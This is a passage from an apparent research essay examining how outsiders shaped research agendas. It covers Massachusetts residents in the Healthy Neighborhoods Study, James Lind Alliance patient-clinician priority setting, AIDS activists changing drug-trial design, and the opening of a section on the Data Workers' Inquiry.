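- The odds ratio was only 1.23 before any adjustment and 1.96 after adjustment for background factors such as age, race and education. It reached 3.00 only when the model also included all the other variables that residents had prioritised.
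- Without the 22 surveys that used the old wording, the p-value rose to .062, above the usual threshold of .05.
- The team tested six kinds of change against two measures of health, and only this one of the twelve combinations passed the threshold in the final models. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, at least one would pass by luck about 46% of the time.

The question also did not closely match what the residents had meant. It recorded whether people expected to benefit from a change, which might depend on whether they could afford one of the new flats, but not whether they had any control.

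The team later added questions about whether the average person in the community had a say and whether the respondent was personally involved. The Healthy Neighborhoods Study's *Ownership Of Change* (2022), which draws on thousands of surveys and hundreds of interviews, found that people with more ownership tended to be happier and have better physical and mental health. The better measure and much larger dataset make this link considerably more believable, but they do not show that control makes people healthier, since healthy people may find it easier to go to planning meetings. The Conservation Law Foundation's *New Study Reveals Community Ownership over Urban Development* (2022) overstated the evidence when it called ownership "key to mitigating" the impact of gentrification.

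### The joint analysis group

For the first few years, staff prepared preliminary results and residents analysed the data at workshops held roughly once a cycle. In 2021 the project set up a standing group of nine or ten residents, asking each of the nine neighbourhood teams to name a member. The group met for two hours a month from March 2021 to November 2023. Its three facilitators, all academics and practitioners, lived outside the nine communities. Members wrote research questions and hypotheses, decided how to score answers, coded interviews and interpreted statistical tests. They also helped design and run an annual workshop for everyone else.

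Binet and colleagues (2025) report that working this way takes a lot of money, time and skilled facilitation. They add that results can seem out of reach early on, which hurts morale, and that conflict can disrupt discussions or even damage working relationships. The ownership measure took six years to go from a workshop proposal to a journal article on the fuller version.

Binet and colleagues reported in 2019 that some groups went up to four weeks between design workshops, and staff had to spend time reminding them where they had left off. Residents from different communities did not meet until the first analysis workshops in December 2016, and later said they would have liked more contact. One man complained that the academics deferred too much to residents' experience and should contribute more of their own expertise. He later said he decided to trust them only because they responded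 with curiosity and did not become defensive.

People involved in the project wrote both accounts. No residents helped write the 2019 account, in which the team acknowledges that it had not formally evaluated residents' experience. Residents co-wrote the later case study, but the facilitators proposed it and did the first analysis of the discussion notes. Anyone who left the project unhappy would probably not appear in either account.

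### What changed in housing and planning

The clearest change was at the property fund, which revised the scorecard it uses to assess projects, according to *What's Different When the Community Collects the Data?* (2021). The article appeared in Shelterforce, a housing magazine that also receives money from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation. Under the new scorecard, projects get credit for community control or ownership, for example through a community land trust, and are also assessed on what the developer changed after hearing from residents. Andrew Seeder, who worked as the link between the study and the fund, said this came directly from what the resident researchers were finding. At the time of the article, the first fund had invested $22.3 million in nine projects, and its managers were raising $50 million for a second.

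So a measure that residents proposed affected how an investor judges buildings. But the investor was the study's own sister organisation, which had good reason to listen, as the fifth expectation would suggest. Shelterforce also gives no example of the new scorecard leading to a different building or a lower rent.

Elsewhere, residents mostly used the findings for campaigning and local projects. Arcaya and colleagues mention public testimony and support for an ordinance to limit evictions. In *Participatory Action Research: By Communities, For Communities*, written for the Conservation Law Foundation, Sarah White describes how David Underhill, a public housing tenant in Fall River, helped refine a survey of tenants and took their concerns about security and cleanliness to particular buildings. In New Bedford, the data showed that residents born abroad were less involved in civic life, so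 the team commissioned a mural for the Cape Verdean community that included an "I Voted" badge. White reports no new law or planning decision resulting from the study.

### How much was open to residents

Residents could not choose the general subject, the nine places or the main funder. Someone in Lynn who thought bad schools did more harm than new flats could have proposed survey questions about schools, but could not have turned the project into a study of education. This roughly matches the first expectation.

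The original question changed, however. The Healthy Neighborhoods Study's *Photo Library* page lists nine research publications, on subjects such as financial insecurity, Covid-19, moving house and ownership of change. None of the descriptions mentions how the fund's buildings affected anyone's health, which was the reason for the first grant. Residents and their organisations were only partly responsible for this change, because Gavin and Arcaya had started to move away from a plain evaluation before any partner joined. Still, the partners influenced the study's purpose more than the second expectation would suggest for people who joined after it was funded.

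Residents gained the most control in 2021, six years in, when they had questions about the housing market that their own surveys could not answer. In *Developing a Participatory Action Research Analytic Network*, Williams, Abreu and colleagues (2024) explain how eight residents and three staff members looked for academics who could answer them. The group wanted to identify "the systems of benefit and harm influencing development" in their neighbourhoods and learn how they worked. Staff invited proposals, and each research team gave a 20-minute presentation in plain language. Residents interviewed the teams and rated them with red, yellow or green cards. They chose three teams and gave each $20,000 and eight to ten months. The money still came from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, but under the consortium's rules no organisation could make budget decisions for the others without their consent.

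One of the three teams had too much missing data to answer its question in full. Another finished its analysis but not the online tool that would have let residents look up corporate landlords and their eviction records. The third built a tool for finding subsidised housing and comparing its cost with what residents could afford, according to Northeastern University's *Northeastern partners in community-driven research focused on tackling housing disparities*. Residents added local detail from newspapers and social media to the first team's general overview of the property market. They also used the network's results in an Affordability Report Card for judging new housing schemes, which they were still piloting in 2024.

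## Patients and clinicians choosing questions for medical research

Residents in Massachusetts helped to reshape one study after its leaders had secured funding and chosen the subject. The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative that began in 2004, tries to involve people earlier and on a wider scale. It brings together patients, carers (often relatives who look after them) and clinicians to agree on the ten questions about a condition that they most want research to answer, before anyone has designed a study. The Alliance does not pay for the studies, so it relies on others to act on each list.

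Madden and Morley (2016), in *Exploring the challenge of health research priority setting in partnership*, trace the Alliance to the evidence-based medicine movement rather than to patient campaigns. That movement wants doctors to rely on fair tests of treatments, and its influence shows in the Alliance's methods. The Alliance calls an unanswered question an "uncertainty", a word that confused many people when they first saw it, and in its early years it accepted only questions about treatments.

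### From an open survey to a top ten

The James Lind Alliance works through "priority setting partnerships", each covering one condition or area of care. According to *The James Lind Alliance* (Maeso, 2023), the process takes 12 to 18 months. Each partnership must find its own funding, often from a charity or a university. An Alliance adviser chairs the steering group of patients, carers and clinicians that runs it. Drug companies may not take part, and researchers who do not treat patients may not vote, because they have an interest in what the field studies next.

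Madden helped run a partnership on pressure ulcers (bedsores) between 2009 and 2013. It began by using surveys, meetings, emails and tweets to ask patients, carers and clinicians what they wanted research to find out. The 359 submissions produced 960 questions. The team separated out those that were not about treatment or prevention and merged similar ones.

The team then checked that each question was unanswered by searching for systematic reviews, which bring together all the sound studies on a subject. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, explain that a question counts as unanswered if no reliable review from the past three years covers it, or if a review's confidence interval for the treatment's effect includes the possibility of no effect. The pressure ulcer team found a reliable answer to just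 one of its questions.

People with experience of the condition then vote, which cuts the list to 20 or 30 questions. *Ethics and health research priority setting* notes that the answers of patients and carers carry the same weight as those of clinicians. In the pressure ulcer vote, 141 people scored questions from 1 to 10 and gave most of them above-average marks. One patient objected that all the questions were very important, so it was hard not to rate them that way.

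The last step is a workshop where 12 to 30 people use nominal group technique, taking turns to give their views and then ranking the options. Small groups rank the shortlist, staff add up the scores, and people then move to new groups and start again from the combined ranking. After up to three rounds, the whole group decides the top ten, though the pressure ulcer partnership ended up with twelve. The turn-taking and neutral facilitators are meant to stop confident people from dominating, which was one of the complaints about village meetings in development projects. They only partly succeeded in the pressure ulcer partnership, where some patients and carers felt that certain professionals were not listening to them.

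Other people never reached the workshop. The patients who answered the surveys were younger than most people with pressure ulcers and more likely to live at home, so the team visited two care homes. Most residents were happy to chat but did not want to do the ethics paperwork. The few at-risk residents who did talk to the team found it hard to discuss an injury they might never have when other illnesses were already troubling them. Members of the public consulted about AI catastrophes may well have the same difficulty.

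More than 150 partnerships have now finished. *What Matters Most* (2026) reports one on childhood cancer in Australia that followed the same steps. Maeso's closest example to AI is a 2018 partnership on digital technology for mental health, which came several years before large numbers of people began discussing their troubles with chatbots.

### Drugs and everything else

The first evidence that patients and researchers want different studies came from research on arthritis. Tallon, Chard and Dieppe (2000), in *Relation between agendas of the research community and the research consumer*, compared published research on osteoarthritis of the knee with what patients, rheumatologists, physiotherapists and general practitioners wanted. According to Crowe and colleagues, the vast majority of the published treatment studies were of drugs, and none of these groups had much enthusiasm for drug trials.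 They wanted better tests of physiotherapy, surgery, and education and coping strategies for people in long-term pain. This finding was one of the reasons for setting up the Alliance.

Crowe and colleagues looked for the same mismatch across many conditions. They took 149 priorities from the first 14 partnerships, which finished between 2007 and 2013 and covered subjects from asthma to schizophrenia. They then classified the 126 treatments these priorities mentioned. For comparison, they drew a random sample of 879 non-commercial and 803 commercial trials from the World Health Organization's registry of clinical trials, all registered between 2003 and 2012 and recruiting in the UK.

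| Type of treatment | Partnerships' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals | 18% (23) | 37% (397) | 86% (689) |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% (29) | 31% (332) | 11% (89) |
| Education, exercise, psychological and physical therapy, social care, diet and other | 59% (74) | 32% (340) | 3% (20) |
| All treatments mentioned | 126 | 1,069 | 798 |

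(The paper's own figures for non-commercial trials do not quite add up, so that column uses the counts on Maeso's slides.)

Companies mostly test drugs, since they can sell a new drug much more easily than a new exercise. But even in the non-commercial trials, drugs made up twice as large a share of treatments as they did in patients' and clinicians' priorities.

However, the study probably exaggerates the gap. Crowe and colleagues acknowledge that a trial registry may miss research using other methods, which are often better for studying a service or a coping strategy. They also put questions that named no treatment under "other", in the bottom row of the table. One of these was "Which treatments could reduce weight gain in schizophrenia?", which a drug trial might well answer. The sample included trials on any condition, while only one of the 14 partnerships was about cancer, which has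 a great many drug trials. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences between illnesses rather than between patients and researchers. Tallon and colleagues avoided that problem by studying a single condition. Since the two studies agree, the mismatch is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The mismatch is also between researchers and a mixed group, because clinicians helped to choose every priority. *Learning from JLA Evaluations* (Crowe, 2015), a report on a symposium about the Alliance's work, describes Seilin Uhm's analysis of the voting in a partnership on premature birth. Service users were more interested in questions about care during pregnancy, and clinicians in questions about care after the birth. A joint top ten hides this sort of disagreement. One speaker, Sandy Oliver, suggested focusing on what each group wanted even where they differed. The eczema partnership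 had already done something similar by publishing 14 priorities divided into those of patients and carers, those of clinicians, and those they shared.

People other than patients can also broaden a research agenda. Iain Chalmers, one of the Alliance's founders, and his colleagues compared trials that the main non-commercial British funders had supported between 1980 and 2002. The Medical Research Council and the medical charities mostly chose among researchers' proposals, and they funded a narrow range of trials, mainly of drugs and mainly for cancer and heart disease. The health departments and the National Health Service (NHS) mostly decided what they wanted to know and then invited proposals, and their trials covered many more treatments and illnesses. These bodies had different jobs, so the method of funding may not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison suggests that a public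 funder can move a field away from researchers' habits by writing the questions itself, as the first of the five expectations implies.

### Whether anyone funds the questions

Nobody seems to have counted how many top-ten questions have led to funded research, and the evidence on funding consists mostly of examples and interviews. Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships*, knew of no formal audit, although more than 100 partnerships had used the method by then. Crocker, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*, sorted 515 priorities from 51 partnerships into 89 themes and subthemes so that funders could see what people with different conditions had in common. The seven main themes include quality of life, carers and families, and social influences on health.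 The sorting does not show which priorities have been funded.

The Alliance's best-known example is breathing exercises for asthma. The seventh question on the asthma list was about their benefits as a form of physical therapy, and Crowe and colleagues report that a randomised trial received funding as a result. They quote Stephen Holgate, chair of the UK Respiratory Research Collaborative, as saying that without the partnership nobody would have identified the subject as one with "so much enthusiastic support". Researchers may well have thought of breathing exercises before, but on Holgate's account they did not know how much patients and clinicians wanted to find out whether the exercises worked.

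It also helped that the question named both a treatment and a condition, which made it easy to turn into a trial. Staley and Crowe (2019), in *More than a Top 10*, found that older partnerships seemed to have had more success with the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), a large public funder. Those partnerships asked only about treatments, and often phrased their questions in the format that trial designers use, which specifies the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. One partnership leader said this made the questions "instantly fundable".

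Charities that fund research can also act on their own priority lists. After a 2013 partnership on multiple sclerosis (MS), the MS Society put just over £1 million towards a £5 million trial of high-dose simvastatin for the progressive form of the disease, and persuaded the NIHR and an American charity to contribute. Its research director said it would have been very hard to justify spending so much on something that was not a top priority. Patients' priorities can therefore sometimes lead to drug trials. Another charity, Marie Curie, compared 83 questions about end-of-life care with a database of British research grants. It found that 15 had little or no funding, including four about bereavement that had none, and used the results to choose topics for its next call for proposals.

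Partnerships without a funder of this kind have done worse. Cellulitis, a skin infection, has no patient charity, and the leader of its partnership said there were not enough people to keep the priorities "up in the air". In Lyme disease, where doctors and patients disagree about the chronic form, the patient organisation could not get any clinical researchers to join the steering group. Seven years later, no UK research had taken up any of the partnership's priorities, although researchers in other countries had shown some interest. This roughly matches the fifth expectation for cases where nobody has to respond.

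Staley and colleagues interviewed 20 people with knowledge of 25 partnerships, and heard of no researcher who had changed plans in order to study a listed priority or dropped a topic because it was not on a list. Researchers mostly used a top ten list to strengthen applications for studies they already wanted to do, though one said that having the list beside her kept her going through a difficult application. Only three of the 20 were outside researchers who had worked with a list, so the interviews could easily have missed people who did change course. But both interviewers had worked with the Alliance for years and had no obvious reason to play down its influence.

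Some interviewees also worried that researchers would "game the system" by fitting a favourite project under a broad priority. One partnership leader said the questions were so broad that it was hard to do any research in the field without addressing one of them. A charity that counts grants matching its top ten priorities may therefore record a success even when researchers are doing the same work they would have done anyway.

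The NIHR has since given researchers more reason to start from the lists. Edinburgh Neuroscience's *NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships (rolling call)* describes a standing invitation to propose studies that answer the Alliance's priorities, and Fuse's *Funding opportunities* still listed the call in July 2026. The NIHR does not have to fund any particular question, but researchers who choose one from the lists can apply for funding to study it.

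### What rewording removes

A woman whose husband had MS wrote to the pressure ulcer partnership. He was completely paralysed, and one of his sores still bled repeatedly after more than eight years of treatment. It hurt so much that they no longer went out, and it got worse whenever he went into a hospice to give her a break. Madden replied with six questions the letter might raise, including how well two particular dressings worked and whether better pain relief would make him keener to go out. The woman was interested in these, but said on the phone that she most wanted to know how to make the sore heal.

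The six questions were reasonable, and several could have led to useful trials. But "how do you make it heal?" does not name a treatment to test, so it did not fit the format. Madden recorded the damage during hospice stays as a safeguarding concern rather than a research question, although someone could study why sores get worse in respite care. That would have been a question about an institution, the kind that affected people should ask more often under the third expectation.

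Merging questions removes more detail. The partnership's first priority was "How effective is repositioning in the prevention of pressure ulcers?" It covered more specific questions, such as whether turning a patient every two hours works better than every four, and how being woken affects the partner who shares the bed. A researcher who read only the merged question would probably think of how often to turn the patient but miss the effect on the partner.

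Snow, Crocker and Crowe (2015), in *Missed opportunities for impact in patient and carer involvement*, examined the 1,143 suggestions that 583 people sent to the partnership on type 1 diabetes. The partnership rejected 249 of them at the first stage, usually because they were not about treatment. Of the people who had diabetes or cared for someone with it, 35.6% had at least one suggestion rejected, compared with 16.5% of everyone else. Among carers who did not have diabetes themselves, the figure was 53.8%. These percentages are not adjusted for the number of suggestions each person sent, and people who sent more had more chances of a rejection, but at least half of the contributors sent only one.

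Many of the rejected questions were about the causes of diabetes, how to prevent it or how to cure it. At the final workshop, patients and carers noticed that the question of a cure was missing and asked for it to be restored. The partnership brought it back as a question about whether stem cell therapy was an effective treatment or cure, which is much narrower than "can we find a cure?" The excluded questions also covered the quality of care and access to medicines. Patients may know things about these subjects that researchers do not, even if researchers hardly need a survey to learn that people with diabetes want a cure. The project was limited to treatments partly because of its funding, and the steering group had no patient representatives when it applied this limit. The people who framed the project had therefore narrowed the questions before patients could object, which broadly fits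 the first expectation.

The Alliance largely accepted this criticism. At its 2015 symposium, according to Crowe, participants agreed that partnerships needed a plan for excluded questions and should report openly what they left out. They also discussed whether to change the definition of an uncertainty to suit questions that are not about treatment. By 2019 many partnerships covered causes, diagnosis, prognosis and social care. They also usually published the original suggestions beneath each summary question, so researchers could see what people had asked. *Adapting the James Lind Alliance priority setting process to better support patient participation* describes how a partnership on cystic fibrosis also let people answer its survey with a story.

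Publishing the original suggestions helps only if researchers read them. Staley and Crowe found that most researchers and funders worked from the summary alone, and when one partnership offered its full survey responses, nobody asked for them. A broad question leaves out fewer people's concerns than a narrow one about a treatment, but it is harder to fund as it stands, and someone has to narrow it later, usually after the partnership has disbanded. The NIHR's staff wanted the pressure ulcer group to turn its broad priorities into precise questions, but the group thought this was the NIHR's job. It refused because its money was running out and it did not think it had a mandate to reinterpret what hundreds of people had said.

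Funders who narrowed the questions themselves sometimes got them wrong. A partnership on children's mental health asked how parenting styles affect the results of a young person's treatment. Funders kept taking this to be about parents with mental illness, a subject that already had plenty of research. Another funder wrote a call for proposals without consulting anyone from the partnership, and worded it so badly that nobody could write one.

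Few partnerships kept patients or carers involved at this stage, but one case suggests it can make a difference. After a partnership on childhood disability asked how to improve continence, the NIHR invited proposals for a survey of current practice in the NHS. Parents working with a research team pointed out that such a survey would miss everything families did at home. The team added families to the survey and won the grant, and two parents became co-investigators.

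## AIDS activists and the design of drug trials

The patients and carers who sent questions to the James Lind Alliance mostly left researchers to turn those questions into trials. AIDS activists in the United States, by contrast, taught themselves enough virology and statistics in the late 1980s to argue with researchers about how a trial should run. By the early 1990s they had seats on the committees that planned the government's AIDS trials. Their case is a hard test of whether outsiders can learn enough to change a specialised field, because a drug trial is much more difficult to redesign than a questionnaire about rent.

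The fullest account comes from the sociologist Epstein, whose paper *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995) analyses how the activists won researchers' trust and whose book *Impure Science* (1996) tells the longer history. He admits to "strong sympathies" for the activists, but he also interviewed the scientists and officials they fought, and he records many of the activists' mistakes.

### What they objected to

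HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, destroys the T cells the immune system depends on, and patients then die of infections that healthy people fight off. AZT was the first drug approved to treat HIV. In the main trial, 145 patients took AZT and 137 took a placebo, a dummy pill that looked the same. Monitors stopped the trial in September 1986, when 19 people on the placebo and one on AZT had died.

The trial gave a clear answer, but a trial like this could succeed only if enough people on the placebo fell ill or died. Patients noticed this, and in Miami they opened the capsules and learned to tell bitter AZT from the sweet placebo. The manufacturer, Burroughs Wellcome, made the placebo bitter too, so patients took their pills to chemists for analysis. Others pooled their pills so that everybody got some of the drug. Pooling makes the two groups more alike, so the trial takes longer to show a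 difference. Researchers insisted that their blood tests found little pooling.

The placebo was only one of the activists' complaints.

| Complaint | Researchers' reason for the rule | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo groups | Patients may improve for reasons other than the drug | Trials in advanced AIDS compared new drugs with AZT instead; placebos continued elsewhere |
| Strict entry rules | Similar patients give a clearer result | Leading statisticians and researchers backed broader entry in 1990 |
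| Bans on other medicines | A second drug may confuse the result | Trials increasingly allowed them |
| Deaths and new infections as the measure of success | These are what a drug is meant to prevent | Regulators accepted T-cell counts for some drugs from 1991 |
| No access outside a trial | Nobody would enrol if they could get the drug elsewhere | A "parallel track" supplied some drugs from 1989 |

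The entry rules could be so strict that trials had trouble finding participants. At one New York site, researchers screened 150 people with AIDS for a trial of the drug ddI and found three who were eligible. Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist who was going blind from an eye infection, said, "You only get to be a pure subject once." He could not join a trial because he had already tried another drug for the infection.

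David Byar, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, thought many of these rules unnecessary. If a trial assigns enough people to its groups at random, those who take other medicines or have abnormal blood results should end up in each group in similar numbers, so the comparison stays fair. Doctors would also later prescribe the drug to such people and needed to know how they would react. Including them makes a trial less efficient, however, so it may have to be larger or longer.

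### How they learned

Activists usually started with a trial that was recruiting patients and worked back to how the drug acted, how the virus copied itself and which agency approved what. Mark Harrington, who was writing film scripts when he joined the protest group ACT UP in New York, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand. The list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein in San Francisco took home a foot-high stack of papers and understood none of it at first. After about ten readings, she decided that medicine was a subculture with its own lingo, like surfing.

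Iris Long, who had been a pharmaceutical chemist for 20 years, taught ACT UP's recruits, and John James, a former computer programmer, explained new research in his newsletter, *AIDS Treatment News*.

The virologist Douglas Richman told Epstein that Harrington's first talk to researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but that Harrington later became an important contributor. Anthony Fauci directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which ran most of the government's AIDS trials. He thought some activists had no idea what they were talking about and others were more brilliant than some of the scientists.

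The activists changed their views as they learned. ACT UP had called for an end to placebo-controlled trials, but Byar argued that a placebo was sometimes the quickest way to get an answer that patients needed. By 1991 Jim Eigo, one of the group's main writers on trials, accepted placebos in short trials that addressed important questions.

### Testing pentamidine themselves

Pneumocystis pneumonia was the deadliest AIDS-related infection. Inhaling the drug pentamidine as a mist looked like a good way to prevent it, and in February 1987 researchers in NIAID's programme rated a trial as a high priority. They did not start recruiting until June 1988, after more than a year of rewriting the plans and negotiating with the manufacturer, Lyphomed. In the meantime, the activist Michael Callen and others asked Fauci to recommend the drug at once. Fauci refused because he had no data showing that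 it worked. Back in New York, Callen told his colleagues, "We're going to have to test it ourselves."

Callen was on the board of the Community Research Initiative, which opened in May 1987. People with HIV helped decide which trials it ran and whether they used placebos. In San Francisco, a group of doctors who treated AIDS patients set up another trial. NIAID would not fund it, so Lyphomed and the University of California did.

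Leoung, Feigal and colleagues reported the San Francisco results in *Aerosolized pentamidine for prophylaxis against Pneumocystis carinii pneumonia* (1990). They randomly assigned 408 people at 12 centres to 30 mg every two weeks, 150 mg every two weeks or 300 mg every four weeks. After 18 months, the 300 mg group had 8 confirmed cases of the pneumonia during treatment and the 30 mg group had 22, a difference that chance alone would produce in fewer than one in a thousand trials. A drug that prevents more pneumonia at a larger dose almost certainly works. The trial showed this without leaving anyone untreated, but it could not show how much better the drug was than no treatment.

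The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the New York group's offices and paperwork and examined data from both cities. In 1989 it approved pentamidine for preventing the pneumonia. According to Epstein, this was the first time the FDA had approved a drug solely on data from community-based research.

It was a success, though NIAID's researchers had already chosen the question, and in San Francisco doctors rather than patients ran the trial. The community groups mainly got an answer faster. The San Francisco trial also did not include a pair of cheap oral antibiotics that later proved better than pentamidine for people with very few T cells. *NIH AEROSOL PENTAMIDINE CLINICAL STUDY*, an early 1988 report in the trade newsletter the Pink Sheet, describes a small trial of these antibiotics in Miami. None of the 30 patients who took them got the pneumonia, compared with 16 of the 30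 who took nothing. The San Francisco trial had begun before that result came out.

### Seats on the committees

In October 1988 more than a thousand people demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters, demanding faster access to drugs. Activists then turned to NIAID, because faster approval would help little if few drugs were in trials. At an international AIDS conference in Montreal in June 1989, ACT UP handed out its own agenda for treatment research. Susan Ellenberg, NIAID's chief statistician for AIDS trials, annotated a copy. She disagreed with most of it but found parts very sensible, and soon invited activists to join her working group of statisticians.

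At the same conference Fauci changed his mind and supported the parallel track, which Eigo and other New Yorkers had devised. Patients who could not join the trial of a promising drug would get it free while the trial went on. Martin Delaney, who ran the San Francisco group Project Inform, had already told researchers that this might help them. He said that people who enrolled only to get a drug cheated to qualify, took other medicines in secret and dropped out if they learned they were on the placebo. People who could get the drug elsewhere would enrol in the trial only if they were willing to follow its rules. Fauci said he no longer thought it necessary "to hold a gun to their heads".

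The activists' last target was the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, NIAID's national network of trial centres. Its committees of researchers decided in closed meetings which studies to fund. After activists gatecrashed a meeting in late 1989, NIAID offered them an advisory group that would meet the researchers every quarter. They turned it down, much as Arnstein would have advised. In May 1990 a thousand protesters went to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NIAID's parent body, and occupied the office of the network's head. Police arrested 82 of them. Fauci eventually overruled the researchers, opened all the meetings and gave each of 22 community representatives a seat on a committee. Epstein reports that activists were full voting members by 1995.

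### Why researchers listened

The activists got a hearing because of what they knew, but their knowledge cannot have been enough on its own. Statisticians had been making many of the same arguments about entry rules for years, and cancer researchers already followed much of the advice. Byar said that when he and his colleagues set out the reforms in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1990, people usually told him that everyone knew this already, and he replied that they weren't using it.

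Because the experts disagreed, activists could take a side and strengthen it. Conservatives who wanted to deregulate the drug industry also supported the activists against the FDA, an alliance that bewildered liberal politicians.

Protest forced officials to meet the activists, though it worked better against the FDA than against NIAID. Most people can picture an agency withholding a drug from the dying, but a complaint about research priorities is hard to explain in a slogan.

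The activists' control over enrolment was unusual. Epstein calls them an "obligatory passage point", a term he takes from the sociologist Bruno Latour. Researchers needed patients to join trials and follow the rules, and the activists had persuaded researchers that they knew what patients would put up with. Researchers therefore had to respond to the activists, which fits the fifth expectation, that new questions count only where someone has to respond.

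It is difficult to separate these influences when the same people used all of them at once, but there is a helpful comparison within the case. In 1991 the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche postponed the first human trial of a new type of HIV drug called a tat inhibitor. Activists understood the science and had plenty of practice at protest. In early 1993 the company's community advisers resigned together, and activists threatened a boycott. But they could not withhold patients from a trial that the company was not running, and the company went at its own pace. (The drug turned out not to work, at least at the dose tested.)

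Activists had a similar difficulty with laboratory research. In 1992 Harrington and Gregg Gonsalves read every AIDS grant that NIH had made and wrote a plan for reorganising the work. They acknowledged that activists' expertise in trials came from experience, and that most activists had no such experience in basic science. Senator Ted Kennedy used the plan to draft an amendment strengthening NIH's Office of AIDS Research.

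*The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*, a review in Times Higher Education, credits Delaney and others like him with changing the culture of American drug testing. That seems fair about how trials were run, but Epstein gives much less evidence that activists changed which drugs researchers chose to test. This is roughly what the second expectation would predict for people who join after a programme has started.

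### Who spoke for patients

The sociologist Gilbert Elbaz surveyed 413 members of ACT UP in New York and found that 80% were men, 78% were white and 35% had done some postgraduate study. The trials had a similar bias. Black and Latino people made up 42% of adult AIDS patients in 1989 but only 20% of participants in the federal network. Activists thought this was unfair, and that a drug might work differently in people who weren't white men, so they campaigned to change it, but they were less good at sharing their own access to officials.

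ACT UP's Women's Caucus had to stage a sit-in to get a meeting with NIAID. It won a national conference on women and HIV in December 1990. As the conference closed, three of the women ran into members of ACT UP's treatment committee, mostly men, in the hotel lobby. The committee members were on their way to a social event with the same NIAID officials.

Some of the women proposed a six-month halt to all meetings with the government. Harrington could not believe that people wanted to give up access they had just won. He and the core of the committee left to form the Treatment Action Group. ACT UP also split in San Francisco. One side, mostly white men with HIV, wanted drugs as fast as possible, while the other, which included many of the women and people of colour, wanted to fight inequality in health care as a whole.

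Elbaz describes a gap that opened between "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists. At meetings in New York, the lay experts talked in acronyms and complained of overwork while 20 or 30 people sat silently at the back. When Jason Heyman tried to raise alternative treatments with the community representatives to the federal network, a prominent activist told him to leave the room. Michelle Roland, a leading San Francisco activist, later told Epstein, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists."

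The outsiders were not always right either. Members of the Women's Caucus, most of them white, attacked a planned trial of AZT in pregnant women as unethical and bad science, partly because it seemed to put fetuses before women. Several African American women who were helping to run the trial denounced the critics. The trial went ahead, and in 1994 NIAID announced that 8% of babies whose mothers took AZT had HIV, compared with more than a quarter of those whose mothers took a placebo. This result does not answer the complaint about priorities, but if those activists had been able to veto the trial, the health of many children could have suffered. The women had a stronger case against the official definition of AIDS, which left out illnesses that only women get and so kept some women from claiming benefits, and they eventually got it changed.

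### Faster approval and weaker evidence

The FDA approved ddI in 1991, halfway through a large trial of the drug. The trial still finished, although researchers had feared that nobody would stay in a trial of a drug they could get elsewhere.

The change in how the FDA judged success did more damage. Waiting for deaths takes years, so activists wanted the FDA to use a surrogate marker, a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about, and they proposed the T-cell count. The FDA's advisers agreed, and the agency approved ddI partly on the basis of T-cell counts. In 1992 it approved ddC for use alongside AZT, on condition that the manufacturer did further studies.

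The results of the completed ddI trial agreed with the T-cell counts. The first results of Concorde, a European trial in people with HIV but no symptoms, appeared in April 1993. In that trial, 877 people started AZT at once and another 872 were to start only when they became ill. The first group had higher T-cell counts, but 92% of them were alive after three years, compared with 93% of the second group. Critics pointed out that 282 people in the second group had started AZT before they had symptoms, which might have hidden a benefit of early treatment.

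Two months later an American trial reported on AZT and ddC together. The combination raised T-cell counts more than either drug alone, but 39% of the people taking it became seriously ill or died, compared with 42% on AZT and 43% on ddC. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The FDA had therefore approved the combination based on a marker that did not predict whether patients would do better.

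By 1994 some activists had changed their minds about quick approval. The Treatment Action Group argued that it rewarded companies for making more drugs like AZT, and that companies were avoiding the follow-up studies. The group wanted trials with as many as 5,000 people for the next class of drugs, the protease inhibitors. Lein, in San Francisco, thought the New York activists had lost touch with people who needed something now because, unlike her, they did not answer a hotline. Many of the New Yorkers had HIV themselves and resented the criticism. The FDA kept the faster route and promised companies clearer guidelines.

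The slower route also had problems. Delaney had warned the FDA's advisers that fewer and fewer patients would stay in a trial lasting two or three years. He was probably right, although groups like his encouraged people to move on to the next drug. The hope that combining drugs would help also proved sound, although the evidence for AZT and ddC did not hold up. From 1996, combinations that included a protease inhibitor sharply reduced deaths from AIDS.

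## Data workers investigating their own workplaces

AIDS researchers had to listen to activists partly because they could not run a trial without patients. AI companies similarly depend on data workers, who label the text and images that models learn from, check what models produce and moderate social media posts. Some of this is safety work. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) recounts that workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, reviewed violent material and content depicting child abuse to train ChatGPT's systems. But researchers who studied data workers usually interviewed them and then wrote the paper themselves.

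The Data Workers' Inquiry pays data workers to research their own working conditions. Twenty-five workers from ten countries took part between 2023 and 2025, producing 21 works, including comics, podcasts, films and written reports. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues (2025) describe how they organised the project in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*.

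The project's leader, Milagros Miceli, is a sociologist and computer scientist in Berlin who had studied data work for years. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry* (2025), she recalls sitting with young labellers in the slums of Buenos Aires and meeting Syrian refugees in Bulgaria who labelled satellite images for drones. She published papers about them and won awards, but their working conditions stayed the same. When she proposed that workers do the research and name their employers if they wished, most funders lost interest. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded, agreed to help, and the German research ministry also contributed.

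Miceli based her project on 100 questions that Karl Marx addressed to French workers in 1880 because he believed only they could fully describe their conditions. Her team combined his approach with participatory action research (PAR) so that workers would write the questions as well as answer them.

### How an inquiry worked

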